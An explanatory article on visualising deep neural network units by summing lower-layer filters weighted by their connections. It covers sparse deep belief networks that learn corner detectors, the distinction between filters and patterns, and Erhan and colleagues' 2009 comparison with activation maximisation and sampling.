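# Visualising deep units by summing lower-layer filters weighted by their connections

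## Drawing a deep unit as a sum of lower-layer filters

An artificial neural network for images processes pixel values in stages called layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another for the next layer to use. Each layer is made up of units. A unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and usually passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights. Anyone can inspect them in the finished network, but the numbers alone don't show what they mean. This is easy to solve in the first layer, where each unit's weights form a small image. Units in deeper layers have no such image. The linear combination method creates one for a deeper unit by adding up the images from the layer below, each multiplied by the weight of its connection to the unit.

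The method dates from the first years of deep learning. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) place the breakthrough in training networks of many layers in 2006. They wrote that pictures of the first layer were common in the literature, but that the layers above still needed to be studied in this way. Lee, Ekanadham and Ng had already used weighted sums in *Sparse deep belief net model for visual area V2* to show corner detectors in a network trained on natural images. Erhan and colleagues described the technique in general terms.

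### Units, weights and activation functions

Take a unit in the first layer. Write the image as a list x of pixel values, and the unit's weights as a list w of the same length, one weight for each pixel. The unit's summed input is

a = w · x + b

where w · x means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The constant b, the bias, shifts the total by the same amount for every image. An activation function then turns a into the unit's output.

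Two activation functions matter for this subject. The sigmoid,

sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

squeezes any total into the range between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, a large positive total gives nearly 1, and a large negative total gives nearly 0. The networks of the 2000s that Erhan and colleagues studied used it. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU,

ReLU(a) = max(0, a)

leaves positive totals as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) describes the ReLU and its variants as the default in many current architectures, and also explains why networks have activation functions at all. Without them, a stack of layers would collapse into a single linear transformation, however many layers it had.

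From the second layer upwards, a unit's inputs are the outputs of other units. A connection weight is the number that multiplies one unit's output before it enters a unit in a later layer. Activity in the lower unit raises the upper unit's total if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Lee and colleagues call these two cases excitatory and inhibitory, terms borrowed from neuroscience.

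### Why a first-layer unit makes an image and a second-layer unit does not

A first-layer unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be arranged in the shape of the image. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) uses a small network for handwritten digits as a test case. The network's input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, and it has two hidden layers of 32 units each. Each unit in the first hidden layer has 784 weights, which form a picture when arranged in 28 rows of 28, with positive weights printed white, negative weights black and zero grey. This picture, or the pattern of weights behind it, is the unit's filter.

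AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 96 filters in its first layer, each 11 by 11 pixels, with separate weights for red, green and blue. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) points out that these weights correspond to the three colours of the image, so each filter can be displayed directly as a colour picture.

Such a picture is useful because the summed input measures how well the image matches the filter. For example, the pixels of a 2 by 2 patch can be listed in reading order (top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right), with brightness measured from mid-grey so that dark pixels are negative. The filter (1, −1, 1, −1) is then a vertical edge, light on the left and dark on the right. A patch with that pattern gives a total of 4. The reversed patch gives −4, and a patch that is light above and dark below gives 0. Among all patches of equal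 overall strength, the one with the highest total is the filter itself, rescaled. Erhan and colleagues make the same point for first-layer units in general. Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations with Convolutional Deep Belief Networks*, call the weights of such a unit its "basis" vector and describe the unit as likely to switch on whenever the input matches that vector.

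A unit in the second hidden layer of the digit network has 32 weights, one for each unit in the first layer. None of these weights corresponds to a pixel, and the first-layer units are in no particular order, so drawing the weights as a row of 32 shades of grey would not produce a meaningful picture.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in the image, keep a spatial arrangement in their upper layers, but the weights there are still hard to visualise. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes the weights of a convolutional unit as a block with a width, a height and a number of input channels. In the first layer the channels are the three colours. In later layers they are the outputs of the filters below, usually far too many to print as colours. *A Survey on Understanding, Visualizations, and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks*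 (2021) shows that printed second-layer weights are hard to understand because the viewer does not know what the previous layer's outputs look like in terms of pixels.

As of late 2026, the first layer is still the easiest to read, even for an AI model. Goworek and colleagues gave the language model GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of small networks they had trained on three new games. GPT-6 Astra worked out where things were on the board, which a person can also see from a simple heatmap of the input layer, but it mostly missed how the games worked.

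### The weighted sum

The linear combination method gets around the missing pixels by borrowing them from the layer below. Suppose the first layer has n units with filters w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, and the second-layer unit has connection weights v₁, v₂, …, vₙ to them. Multiply each filter by its connection weight and add the results, pixel by pixel:

p = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + vₙwₙ

The list p has one number per pixel, so it can be displayed as an image, just like a first-layer filter. A negative connection weight swaps a filter's light and dark areas in the sum.

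The picture can also be written as the matrix product v'W. The matrix W holds the filters, with one row per first-layer unit and one column per pixel, and v' is the row of connection weights. In the digit network, v' has 32 numbers and W has 32 rows and 784 columns, so v'W is a row of 784 numbers that can be reshaped into a 28 by 28 image.

On the 2 by 2 patch, a second-layer unit with connections to three first-layer units works out as follows.

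| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Connection weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 (vertical edge) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.9 |
| Filter 2 (horizontal edge) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Filter 3 (diagonal) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Sum of all three | 1.6 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.8 | |
| Sum of the two largest terms | 1.7 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −1.7 | |

The top left pixel of the full sum, for instance, is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.6. The two edges reinforce each other at the top left, where both are light, and at the bottom right, where both are dark. They nearly cancel at the other two pixels, leaving them grey. The resulting pattern is about as close to a corner as four pixels allow, and neither edge filter contains it on its own.

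The last row of the table leaves out the third filter. This is truncation, which keeps only the k filters with the largest connection weights, here with k = 2. Erhan and colleagues specify that "largest" refers to absolute value, so a strongly inhibitory connection ranks above a weakly excitatory one. The person drawing the picture chooses k. If k is small, the chosen filters can be shown next to the sum, so a viewer can check by eye which edges went into which corner.

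The same procedure can be repeated to draw a third-layer unit. Its connection weights u₁, u₂, … lead to second-layer units, whose pictures p₁, p₂, … now take the place of filters. The third-layer unit's picture is u₁p₁ + u₂p₂ + …, and the sum can again include only the largest weights. In matrix form, the full sum is u'VW, where each row of V holds the connection weights of one second-layer unit. Keeping k terms at each of the two steps puts at most k × k first-layer filters into the final image. Erhan and colleagues describe this recursion and credit it to Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009), but that paper, *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, explicitly describes the weighted sum only for the second layer.

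The small example extends to a third layer. Suppose the middle layer has a second unit, with weights −0.9 and 0.8 to the two edge filters. Its picture is (−0.1, 1.7, −1.7, 0.1), a corner that is light at the top right. If a third-layer unit connects to each of the two corner units with a weight of 0.5, its picture is half of one truncated picture plus half of the other. This gives (0.8, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8), which is light above and dark below. The vertical edge cancels because it has opposite signs in the two corners, leaving the horizontal edge.

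### What the picture asserts about the unit

Drawing a second-layer unit as the picture p = v'W treats it as a first-layer unit whose filter is p. This would be exactly right if the first-layer units passed on their summed inputs unchanged. The second-layer unit would then receive v₁(w₁ · x) + v₂(w₂ · x) + … plus a constant from the biases, which equals p · x plus that constant. Light pixels would raise its total where the picture is light and lower it where the picture is dark, and the unit would respond most to the picture itself.

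Truncating the sum relies on a second claim, that the filters most strongly connected to a unit are enough to characterise it. Erhan and colleagues state this as the assumption behind the method.

People wanted such a picture because it needs only the weights. The obvious alternative is to run a large collection of images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most. Erhan and colleagues point out that someone then has to decide how many images to keep and how to combine them, and that it is hard to tell which part of each image the unit was responding to. Activation maximisation, which they proposed, needs no image collection. It builds an image from scratch by repeated small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the activation rises fastest, but someone has to choose a step size and a stopping rule. A third approach, drawing sample images from the network with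 the unit switched on, works only for networks that can generate images. Erhan and colleagues describe the weighted sum as "simple and efficient". It takes one matrix multiplication and gives the same result every time.

Researchers still value methods that need no data. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) study CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space. They object that explanations based on a model's activations depend on large datasets and take on their biases. Their method uses only the weights, though it describes what it finds in words rather than pictures.

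The weighted sum leaves out two things. The first is the filters that truncation drops. In the worked example this loss is small, because the third filter changes each pixel by 0.1. But a real unit may have hundreds of connections, and Voss and colleagues report that the large weights usually come with many small ones. If a hundred dropped filters with a weight of 0.1 each had the same value at a pixel, together they would change it as much as ten filters with that value and a weight of 1.

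The other is the activation function, which the sum skips. Suppose all biases are zero for the unit in the table, and the network sees a patch that is grey except for one light pixel at the top left, (1, 0, 0, 0). Each of the three first-layer totals is 1. A ReLU leaves them unchanged, so the second-layer unit receives 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.6, exactly the value of that pixel in the full picture. If the light pixel is at the bottom right instead, the first-layer totals are −1, −1 and 1. The ReLU turns the first two into zero, so the unit receives only −0.1, although the picture has −1.8 there, which suggests strong inhibition.

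With sigmoids, a uniformly grey patch gives every first-layer unit an output of 0.5 and the second-layer unit a total of 0.8. In the same two patches as before, the light pixel at the top left raises that total by about 0.37, and the one at the bottom right lowers it by about 0.42. These changes are both about 0.23 times the picture's values of 1.6 and −1.8. The factor is the same for both because all the first-layer totals in this example are equally far from zero.

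## Corner detectors in a sparse network trained on natural images

Lee, Ekanadham and Ng wanted to know whether units in a network's second layer would resemble neurons in V2, an area of the mammalian cortex that receives visual signals after its neighbour V1. Many V1 neurons respond to an edge at one position and orientation, and by 2007 several learning methods had produced similar edge filters from photographs. Nobody had made a serious quantitative comparison between a deep network and V2. Lee and colleagues trained a second layer on top of a layer of edge filters, then drew the weighted sums to see what its units responded to, so that they could compare them with V2 neurons.

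### A network that runs in both directions

The network is built from restricted Boltzmann machines. Each has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units, which are either on (1) or off (0). Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but the machine is called "restricted" because units in the same layer don't connect to each other. Each connection has a single weight that is used in both directions.

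The machine is a probability model. It gives every combination of an image x and a list of hidden states h a number called the energy, and a combination is more probable the lower its energy. For real-valued pixels, Lee (2010), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Sparse Hierarchical Representations*, defines the energy as follows, written here in terms of filters:

E(x, h) = (x · x) / 2σ² − (c · x + Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ + Σⱼ hⱼ(wⱼ · x)) / σ²

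The filter of hidden unit j is wⱼ and its bias is bⱼ. The list c holds one bias per pixel, and σ sets the amount of noise. Because of the last term, switching a unit on lowers the energy more the better the image matches its filter. Two rules follow from the formula:

probability that unit j is on, given the image = sigmoid((wⱼ · x + bⱼ) / σ²)

average image, given the hidden states = c + Σⱼ hⱼwⱼ

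The upper rule is for recognising and describes an ordinary sigmoid unit whose total input is divided by σ². In the lower rule, which is for generating, each hidden unit that is on adds its filter to the image. Both rules use the same filters.

The goal of training is to make the training images probable under the model. Computing the exact gradient takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues used an approximation called contrastive divergence. It computes the hidden units from a training image, generates a reconstruction from them, and computes the hidden units again from the reconstruction. A weight increases if its pixel and hidden unit are more strongly active together on the training image than on the reconstruction, and decreases in the opposite case.

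### The sparsity penalty and the second layer

An ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine tends to spread its response to an image over many hidden units. On natural images, most earlier attempts had produced diffuse filters rather than edges. Lee and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the training objective:

λ Σⱼ (p − average activation of unit j)²

Lee and colleagues set the target p to 0.02 in the first layer and 0.05 in the second, so a first-layer unit should be on for about one image patch in fifty. The penalty applies only to a unit's average activation, so the unit can still respond strongly to the few patches that match it. In practice, they let the penalty change only the biases. A simplified version of the rule, which gave much the same results, raises a unit's bias when the unit is on too rarely and lowers it when the unit is on too often.

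To get a second layer, they trained one machine on the patches, froze its weights, and computed its hidden activations for every patch. They then trained another sparse machine on these activations. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced this way of stacking machines in 2006, calling the result a deep belief network.

The data were 100,000 patches of 14 by 14 pixels, cut at random from 2,000 natural images. The first machine had 196 visible units, one per pixel, and 400 hidden units. Its learned filters were short edges at many positions and orientations. The second layer had 200 units, each with 400 connection weights to the layer below.

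### Why three filters were enough

Lee and colleagues published two sets of pictures of second-layer units. The larger set shows all 200 units, each as a weighted sum of the first-layer filters it connects to, next to the two to four most strongly connected filters. The smaller set shows units that preferred complex shapes. Each sum in this set includes only the unit's top three filters and appears beside those filters and the three test shapes that activated the unit most.

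Some pictures showed edges lined up end to end, forming a longer contour. Others showed edges meeting at a corner or a junction.

Truncation did little harm in this network because most second-layer weights were very small and only a few were strongly positive or strongly negative. Suppose a unit is connected to 400 unrelated filters of equal strength, three with weights of 1 and 397 with weights of size 0.01 and random signs. If the picture includes only the first three, the 397 dropped terms partly cancel, and their sum is about 0.2 times as strong as a single filter (0.01 times the square root of 397). If the small weights were of size 0.05 instead, the sum would be about as strong as one of the three filters in the picture. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues objected that keeping only the strongest connections can mislead for this kind of reason.

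The training objective did not include a term that rewarded having few large weights. Its penalty limits how often a unit is on but does not restrict its connections. In contrast, the designers of some later transformers, the networks behind language models, deliberately forced most weights to zero during training. Lee and colleagues used real-valued visible units in the second machine for their reported results. When they used binary visible units instead, the second-layer weights were less sparse, but the results were otherwise very similar. A sum of three filters would then leave out more of a unit's total connection weight, even though the units behaved in much the same way.

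### A test with angles

The weighted sum of filters skips the activation function, so a picture of a corner does not prove that the unit responds to corners. Lee and colleagues checked the responses separately, using stimuli from a study of V2 by Minami Ito and Hidehiko Komatsu. *How the early visual system extract angles and junctions* (Ito, 2006) describes recordings from two macaque monkeys performing a fixation task (keeping their gaze on one point). The stimuli were angles, each made of two lines that meet.

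The stimuli form a grid in which one line's orientation changes along the rows and the other's along the columns. Boynton and Hegdé (2004), in *Visual Cortex*, explain that a neuron that responds along a whole row or column is sensitive to one of the lines, regardless of the other. Each diagonal from upper left to lower right contains angles of equal size, and each opposite diagonal contains angles that point the same way. Most V2 neurons responded along rows and columns.

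Boynton and Hegdé reproduced that result with a model neuron that adds the outputs of two linear edge filters. A weighted sum of the filters would show such a neuron exactly, but it would be a poor picture of others in the same data, which responded to a particular angle and only weakly to either of its lines. Ito and Komatsu found 29 neurons with such narrow preferences, which simple addition can't produce.

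Lee and colleagues ran the angles through their whole network, including the sigmoids. For each second-layer unit, they moved the stimuli across the patch to find the position that gave the strongest response, and took all measurements there. They excluded units that responded most to random blurry patches. Then they recorded the angle at which each remaining unit responded most strongly.

| | Share with a peak angle between 60 and 120 degrees |
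|---|---|
| Sparse network | 17% |
| Ordinary network, without the sparsity penalty | 2% |
| V2 neurons recorded by Ito and Komatsu | 22% |

The comparison with the ordinary network is more informative. With long training and suitable settings, Lee and colleagues could sometimes get edge filters in its first layer too, but even then its second layer contained few corner units, so edge filters alone were not enough to produce them. The similarity between 17% and 22% is weaker evidence, because very different mechanisms can give similar percentages. Lee and colleagues did not conclude that the cortex works like their model.

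The percentages also describe the population, so they do not confirm that the picture of any single unit is accurate. There is less published evidence for individual pictures. Lee and colleagues show four units, which they call fairly typical, next to their response grids. All four responded most when the stimulus lined up with their most strongly connected edge filters. In a further test with bars, angles, arcs, circles and three-pointed stars, many units responded mainly to one class of shape. More of them preferred acute angles than obtuse ones, and the fewest preferred stars, which agreed with another set of V2 recordings.

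### How the sparsity setting changes the pictures

In 2012, Hu, Qi and Zhang repeated the experiment in *Hierarchical K-Means Algorithm for Modeling Visual Area V2 Neurons*, with 200 units in each layer and patches from ten natural images. They kept p at 0.02 in the first layer, varied it in the second, and drew each second-layer unit as a weighted sum of first-layer filters. The pictures looked like the plain edges of the first layer at p = 0.02, and like corners and joined edges at p = 0.04. A longer version, *Modeling response properties of V2 neurons using a hierarchical K-means model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014), adds that corners already appear at 0.03 and that the shapes become more complex as p rises.

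A likely reason is that a second-layer unit meant to be active on only 2% of patches can meet that target by copying one first-layer unit, which is also active on 2%. A unit that has to be active twice as often needs to respond to more than one edge. Lee and colleagues used a target of 5% for their second layer, which is high enough for corners to appear. The corners in their pictures therefore depend on their choice of target as well as on the photographs.

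Hu and colleagues also point to the activation function, because a purely linear network could at best reproduce the edge detectors of V1. The weighted sum shows the corners well without using the activation function, even though the network would not have learned useful corner units without it.

Hu and colleagues also obtained corner detectors without Boltzmann machines, using a modified form of K-means. K-means sorts data into clusters and represents each cluster by its centre, the average of its members. In their version, an input belongs to several clusters at once, and each cluster acts as a unit that is on for its members. They stacked two such layers and drew the upper centres as weighted sums of the lower ones. Many looked like corners. In ten upper centres picked at random, most of the 200 entries were close to zero and a few were large, the same distribution that made truncation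 safe for Lee and colleagues.

### Filters and patterns

A viewer can take the picture of a unit to show either what the network multiplies the image by or what appears in the image when the unit is active. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call the first a filter and the second a pattern. They were writing about brain recordings, where researchers often took a large weight on a sensor as a sign that the sensor had picked up the activity of interest.

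Their simplest example needs only two inputs. Suppose a signal s reaches the first input alone, while a disturbance d reaches both equally:

x = s(1, 0) + d(1, 1)

Subtracting the second input from the first recovers s, so the filter is (1, −1). If s is 3 and d is 5, the inputs are 8 and 5, and the filter gives 3. The −1 only cancels the disturbance d. The pattern is (1, 0), because a change in s affects only the first input. Someone who drew the filter as two pixels would see a light one and an equally dark one, and might wrongly conclude that the signal darkens the second pixel.

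The misleading weight can even be the larger one. In another of their examples, the task is to tell apart two conditions that differ only in the first input. The best linear classifier has a filter proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the uninformative second input, because it uses that input to remove the noise the two inputs share. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the correct answer, compared with 0.83 for the first input alone and 0.04 for the second.

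Haufe and colleagues give a formula that turns filters into patterns. For a single output it is

pattern = Σw / (variance of the output)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, a table of how strongly each pair varies together. If s and d are independent and each has a variance of 1, the rows of Σ are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Multiplying them by the filter (1, −1) gives 2 − 1 = 1 and 1 − 1 = 0, which is the pattern (1, 0). The formula needs data, since the filter alone contains no information about how the inputs vary.

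*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) uses the same two-input example to show that a filter's direction depends on the disturbance. If the disturbance changes from (1, 1) to (1, 2), the filter has to become (1, −0.5) to keep cancelling it, even though the signal has not changed.

#### One set of weights for both uses

In a restricted Boltzmann machine, the filter and the pattern are the same by design. The machine multiplies the image by the list wⱼ during recognition and adds the same list to the image during generation. In the example, a single hidden unit with the filter (1, −1) could recover s, but because the filter is also the pattern, it would generate (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

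The weighted sum also shows what a second-layer unit contributes to an image generated by the network. In the version with real-valued visible units, switching on one second-layer unit changes the average values in the first layer by its connection weights v₁, v₂, …, v₄₀₀. Passing these values down through the first machine's generating rule changes the average image by v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … + v₄₀₀w₄₀₀, which is the full weighted sum.

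A first-layer unit can only be on or off, but the calculation allows it to take values such as −2. The University of Toronto's *Explanation of the digit movies* describes how Hinton's deep belief network generates a digit by sampling back and forth between the top layers, then sending the resulting on and off states down to the pixels. If a first-layer unit is normally on 2% of the time, a connection that adds 4 to its total input raises that to about 53%, while one that subtracts 4 lowers it to almost 0%, a change of only two percentage points. Inhibitory connections therefore hardly affect the generated image, but the weighted sum includes them at full strength.

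Hu and colleagues' K-means model avoids this problem because its centres are averages of data. Each connection weight is the share of a cluster's members for which a given first-layer unit is on, so it can't be negative. The weights form a pattern in the first layer's outputs, regardless of what happens when that pattern is converted to pixels.

#### Undoing the whitening

Lee reports that the natural images were whitened, a common step before training that makes the inputs uncorrelated and equally variable. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, and broad gradients are much stronger than fine detail. Whitening weakens the gradients and strengthens the detail.

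Whitening matters here because Haufe and colleagues conclude that a filter can be read directly as a pattern only if the inputs are uncorrelated, which they say is hardly ever true of real brain recordings. Whitening makes the pixels uncorrelated and gives them the equal variances that the formula requires.

The filter and the pattern differ again when drawn in ordinary pixels. Write the whitened image as z = Kx, where K is the whitening matrix. A unit with weights w has the total w · Kx, so the filter that multiplies the original pixels is K'w, where K' is K with its rows and columns swapped. The pattern is K⁻¹w, the image that becomes w when whitened. Suppose K multiplies each component of the image by its spatial frequency, the number of light and dark stripes across the patch. Relative to a coarse component, one with four times as many stripes is then four times stronger in the filter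 than in w and four times weaker in the pattern, so the two pictures differ by a factor of 16 in how they balance detail against broad shading.

Lee and colleagues made this choice explicitly in a side experiment on handwritten digits. They reduced each digit to 69 whitened numbers, trained a sparse machine with 200 hidden units, and multiplied the weights by the unwhitening matrix before drawing them. Many of the pictures looked like pen strokes. These pictures are patterns by Haufe and colleagues' formula, and they show what the digits contain.

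#### Deeper layers of a classifier

Most image networks have no generating rule that ties filters to patterns, and nobody whitens the inputs to their upper layers in this way. Kindermans, Erhan and colleagues measured how much filters and patterns differ in VGG-16, a classifier trained on photographs. For each unit, they used a candidate direction to estimate the part of the input that carried the signal, and subtracted that part. They then tested how well a linear calculation could recover the unit's output from the remainder, which it should do poorly if the direction is right.

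In the first layer, the unit's own weights removed some of the information, so filters and patterns were similar. In the higher layers, the weights did little better than random directions. Directions learned from data did much better in every layer. This is a problem for the linear combination method, which treats a deep unit's connection weights as a list of the features that activate the unit. In VGG-16, many of those weights probably serve to cancel disturbances, so a sum built from them can include edges that those weights help cancel. Replacing the weights with learned patterns addresses the problem, but Kindermans and colleagues needed half of the ImageNet training photographs and three to four hours on four graphics processors to compute the patterns. The weighted sum needs no images.

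## Three ways of drawing the same units, compared in 2009

Lee and colleagues checked their corner units by showing the network lines and angles. Erhan and colleagues tested the weighted-sum method itself by drawing the same second-layer units with two other methods and comparing the pictures. Both of the other methods run the network with its activation functions in place. They did this partly to find out whether these methods would produce patterns like the ones Lee and colleagues had published.

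### Searching for the strongest image

Activation maximisation looks for the image that gives a unit its highest activation, among all images of the same overall strength:

x* = the image x with the largest a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here a(x) is the unit's summed input for the image x. The norm ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values, and ρ is a fixed number. Without this limit the search might never end, because doubling every pixel value doubles w · x in a first-layer unit.

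For a first-layer unit the answer is simply its rescaled filter. There is no such shortcut for a deeper unit, so Erhan and colleagues searched for the best image in small steps:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels.
3. Change the image by a small step in that direction.
4. Rescale the image to the average norm of the training images.
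5. Repeat from step 2 until the activation hardly rises any more.

The pixels can leave the range of the training images along the way. When Erhan and colleagues forced the pixels of digit images to stay between 0 and 1, the results got worse.

A search like this can stop at a local maximum, so different starting images may lead to different pictures. The researcher then has to average them, show them all or keep the one that activates the unit most.

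In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) later argued for optimising an image anyway, instead of collecting photographs that activate the unit, because an optimised image separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies it. Suppose a unit responds to dogs' ears. The photographs that activate it most may also show grass, but if grass doesn't raise the activation, the gradient won't add any.

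### Sampling with one unit held on

The other method relies on a deep belief network's ability to generate images. Erhan and colleagues fixed one second-layer unit at 1, then sampled back and forth between the first and second layers, leaving all the other units free to change. After every 100 rounds, they sent the first-layer states down to the pixels to get an image. The unit's picture is the average of many such images.

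This method has almost nothing to tune apart from the number of samples. But the sampling can get stuck on one kind of image, and the method doesn't work on networks built from auto-encoders, or on a deep belief network after further training with labels.

Bayes' rule connects the two methods:

P(on | x) = P(on) × p(x | on) / p(x)

The left side is the probability that the unit is on for a given image, which rises with the unit's activation. On the right, p(x | on) is how common the image is among samples with the unit held on, and p(x) is how common it is overall. Erhan and colleagues used the rule to show that the two methods give the same picture if nearly all the samples are close to a single image.

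The formula also shows how activation maximisation and sampling can disagree. P(on) is the same for every image, so activation maximisation favours images with a large ratio of p(x | on) to p(x), whereas sampling draws images according to p(x | on) alone. Suppose one image makes up 50% of everything the network generates and 60% of what it generates with the unit on, while for another image these shares are 0.1% and 1%. Sampling mostly produces the first image, but activation maximisation picks the second because its ratio is 10, compared with 1.2 for the first.

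### Objections to the weighted sum

Erhan and colleagues had three objections to the linear combination method. There was no clear way to choose automatically how many filters to keep at each layer. Keeping only the few most strongly connected filters could be misleading, because it ignores the other units in the layer below. The method also bypasses the activation functions between layers, which may be an important part of the model.

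The objections about choosing the number of filters and ignoring some units apply only to a truncated sum. Keeping every filter avoids both problems, although hundreds of small terms may then blur the picture. The weighted sum bypasses the activation functions whether or not it is truncated, which is the reason for comparing it with methods that run the whole network.

### Digits and patches

Erhan and colleagues used two sets of images. One had 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, made by randomly stretching and bending the digits of MNIST, a standard collection. The other had 100,000 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from whitened photographs.

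They trained two kinds of network with three hidden layers: a deep belief network and a stack of denoising auto-encoders, which learn to restore an image after random pixels have turned black or white. They applied activation maximisation to both, but compared all three methods only on the second layer of the deep belief network, with 36 units for the digits and 144 for the patches.

Erhan and colleagues started activation maximisation from nine random images per unit and kept the result with the highest activation. For the weighted sum they kept 100 filters, which they described as a subjective optimum, while Lee and colleagues had needed only three. Erhan and colleagues don't mention a sparsity penalty, and the first-layer filters of their deep belief network trained on photographs did not look like the usual short edges, so they were testing the weighted sum on a different kind of network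 from the one in which it had produced corners.

### What the pictures looked like

The three pictures of a unit often shared features but looked different. On the digits, the average samples almost always looked like a whole digit or like two digits on top of each other. Activation maximisation produced sharper patterns that looked more like parts of images. The weighted sums seemed to show only some of the parts that activation maximisation found.

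Erhan and colleagues suggest that the parts may describe a unit more accurately than the whole digits do, because many other units help to generate each sample. They also found the two methods complementary. With sampling, the viewer has to work out what the examples have in common. Activation maximisation shows a feature, but the viewer then has to think of examples of it.

They were most surprised by how well the search worked. Even for third-layer units, most of the nine starting points led to roughly the same pattern, with similar activations. They also fed each unit's best image back into the network and recorded how strongly it activated the other units. Most images were fairly specific to their own unit.

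### A comparison by eye

Erhan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing the methods. They judged activation maximisation more interesting because of how its pictures looked. They had also chosen the number of filters by eye, which if anything should have helped the weighted sum.

If the pictures were rescaled to the same norm and fed to the network, the one from activation maximisation would activate the unit most by design, unless the search failed. A fairer test would use new images. The weighted sum p predicts that a unit's total changes with p · x, and this prediction can be compared with the unit's actual response. Erhan and colleagues didn't report such a test. Their comparison is good evidence that the weighted sum missed part of the strongest stimulus in these networks, but much weaker evidence about which picture better describes the unit's response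 to ordinary images.

Whether searches from different starting points agreed also depended on the data. With patches of 20 by 20 pixels, they no longer reached a single optimum, and sampling produced so many different kinds of image that their average was meaningless. Erhan and colleagues blamed the greater complexity of the larger patches and doubted that a simple picture of a higher-layer unit would always exist. They expected convolutional networks to help. The weighted sum gives one picture for any patch size only because it involves no search.

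### Later tests of activation maximisation

If the pictures from activation maximisation are unreliable, a disagreement with them is only weak evidence against the weighted sum. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still applies the method to the intermediate layers of convolutional networks and of vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) added new penalties to the search because earlier versions had produced less recognisable images. On larger modern networks, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) still found repetitive patterns and features irrelevant to the unit in the images.

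#### Where the right answer is known

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, tried activation maximisation on a network that predicts human brain activity. They could compare the images with what is roughly expected from neuroscience. The images for the first visual area contained small edges, and those for a region that responds to faces contained eyes, noses and mouths. The images for a region that responds to scenes contained only straight lines, which they declined to interpret.

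The method therefore recovered much of what it should have, but it needed a correction. Maximising one region alone tended to activate many others, so Bladon and Bent subtracted the average activity of the rest of the cortex. The best face image raised the predicted activity to 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for the one photograph of a face they tested. The image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. Erhan and colleagues' rule of keeping the highest of nine results could fail in the same way, although this mattered little when most starting points gave similar results.

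#### Different routes through the network

An image can activate a unit strongly without activating the lower layers the way photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested this in InceptionV1, a classifier trained on photographs. They used last-layer units, which each stand for a known class, such as a kind of animal. For ten classes, they compared the activations caused by optimised images with those caused by photographs, layer by layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is that between photographs of different classes.

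Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the optimised images scored close to 0, meaning that an optimised image for a class was about as similar to photographs of that class as a photograph of something else would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. Photographs of objects the network had never been trained to classify did not show the same drop, so unfamiliar content alone can't explain it. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that activation maximisation displays an arbitrary picture, with almost no change in accuracy.

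The result doesn't apply directly to the 2009 networks, which were much smaller and had only one layer below the units compared. But it shows that a sharp picture that strongly activates a unit can be a poor guide to how a network processes photographs.

#### What a single best image leaves out

Even a correct maximum can leave out much of what a unit responds to. *Diverse feature visualizations* (Cadena, 2018) found units in early layers of a classifier that respond almost equally to a striped pattern wherever its light and dark stripes fall. If such a unit adds the outputs of two ReLU units with opposite filters, w and −w, each with a connection weight of 1, it responds equally to the pattern w and to its negative. Activation maximisation finds one or the other, depending on the starting image, so several starts can reveal both. The weighted sum of the filters is w − w = 0, which appears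 as a blank grey square. Erhan and colleagues noticed units in their networks that resembled complex cells, neurons known for this kind of response.

Inhibition causes the opposite problem. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, built a small network by hand in which one output sums a rightward-motion detector with a weight of 1 and a leftward-motion detector with a weight of −1. The input that activated this output most showed only rightward motion, and didn't reveal that leftward motion suppresses the output. The input that activated it least showed the leftward motion. Both effects can be read from the connection weights.

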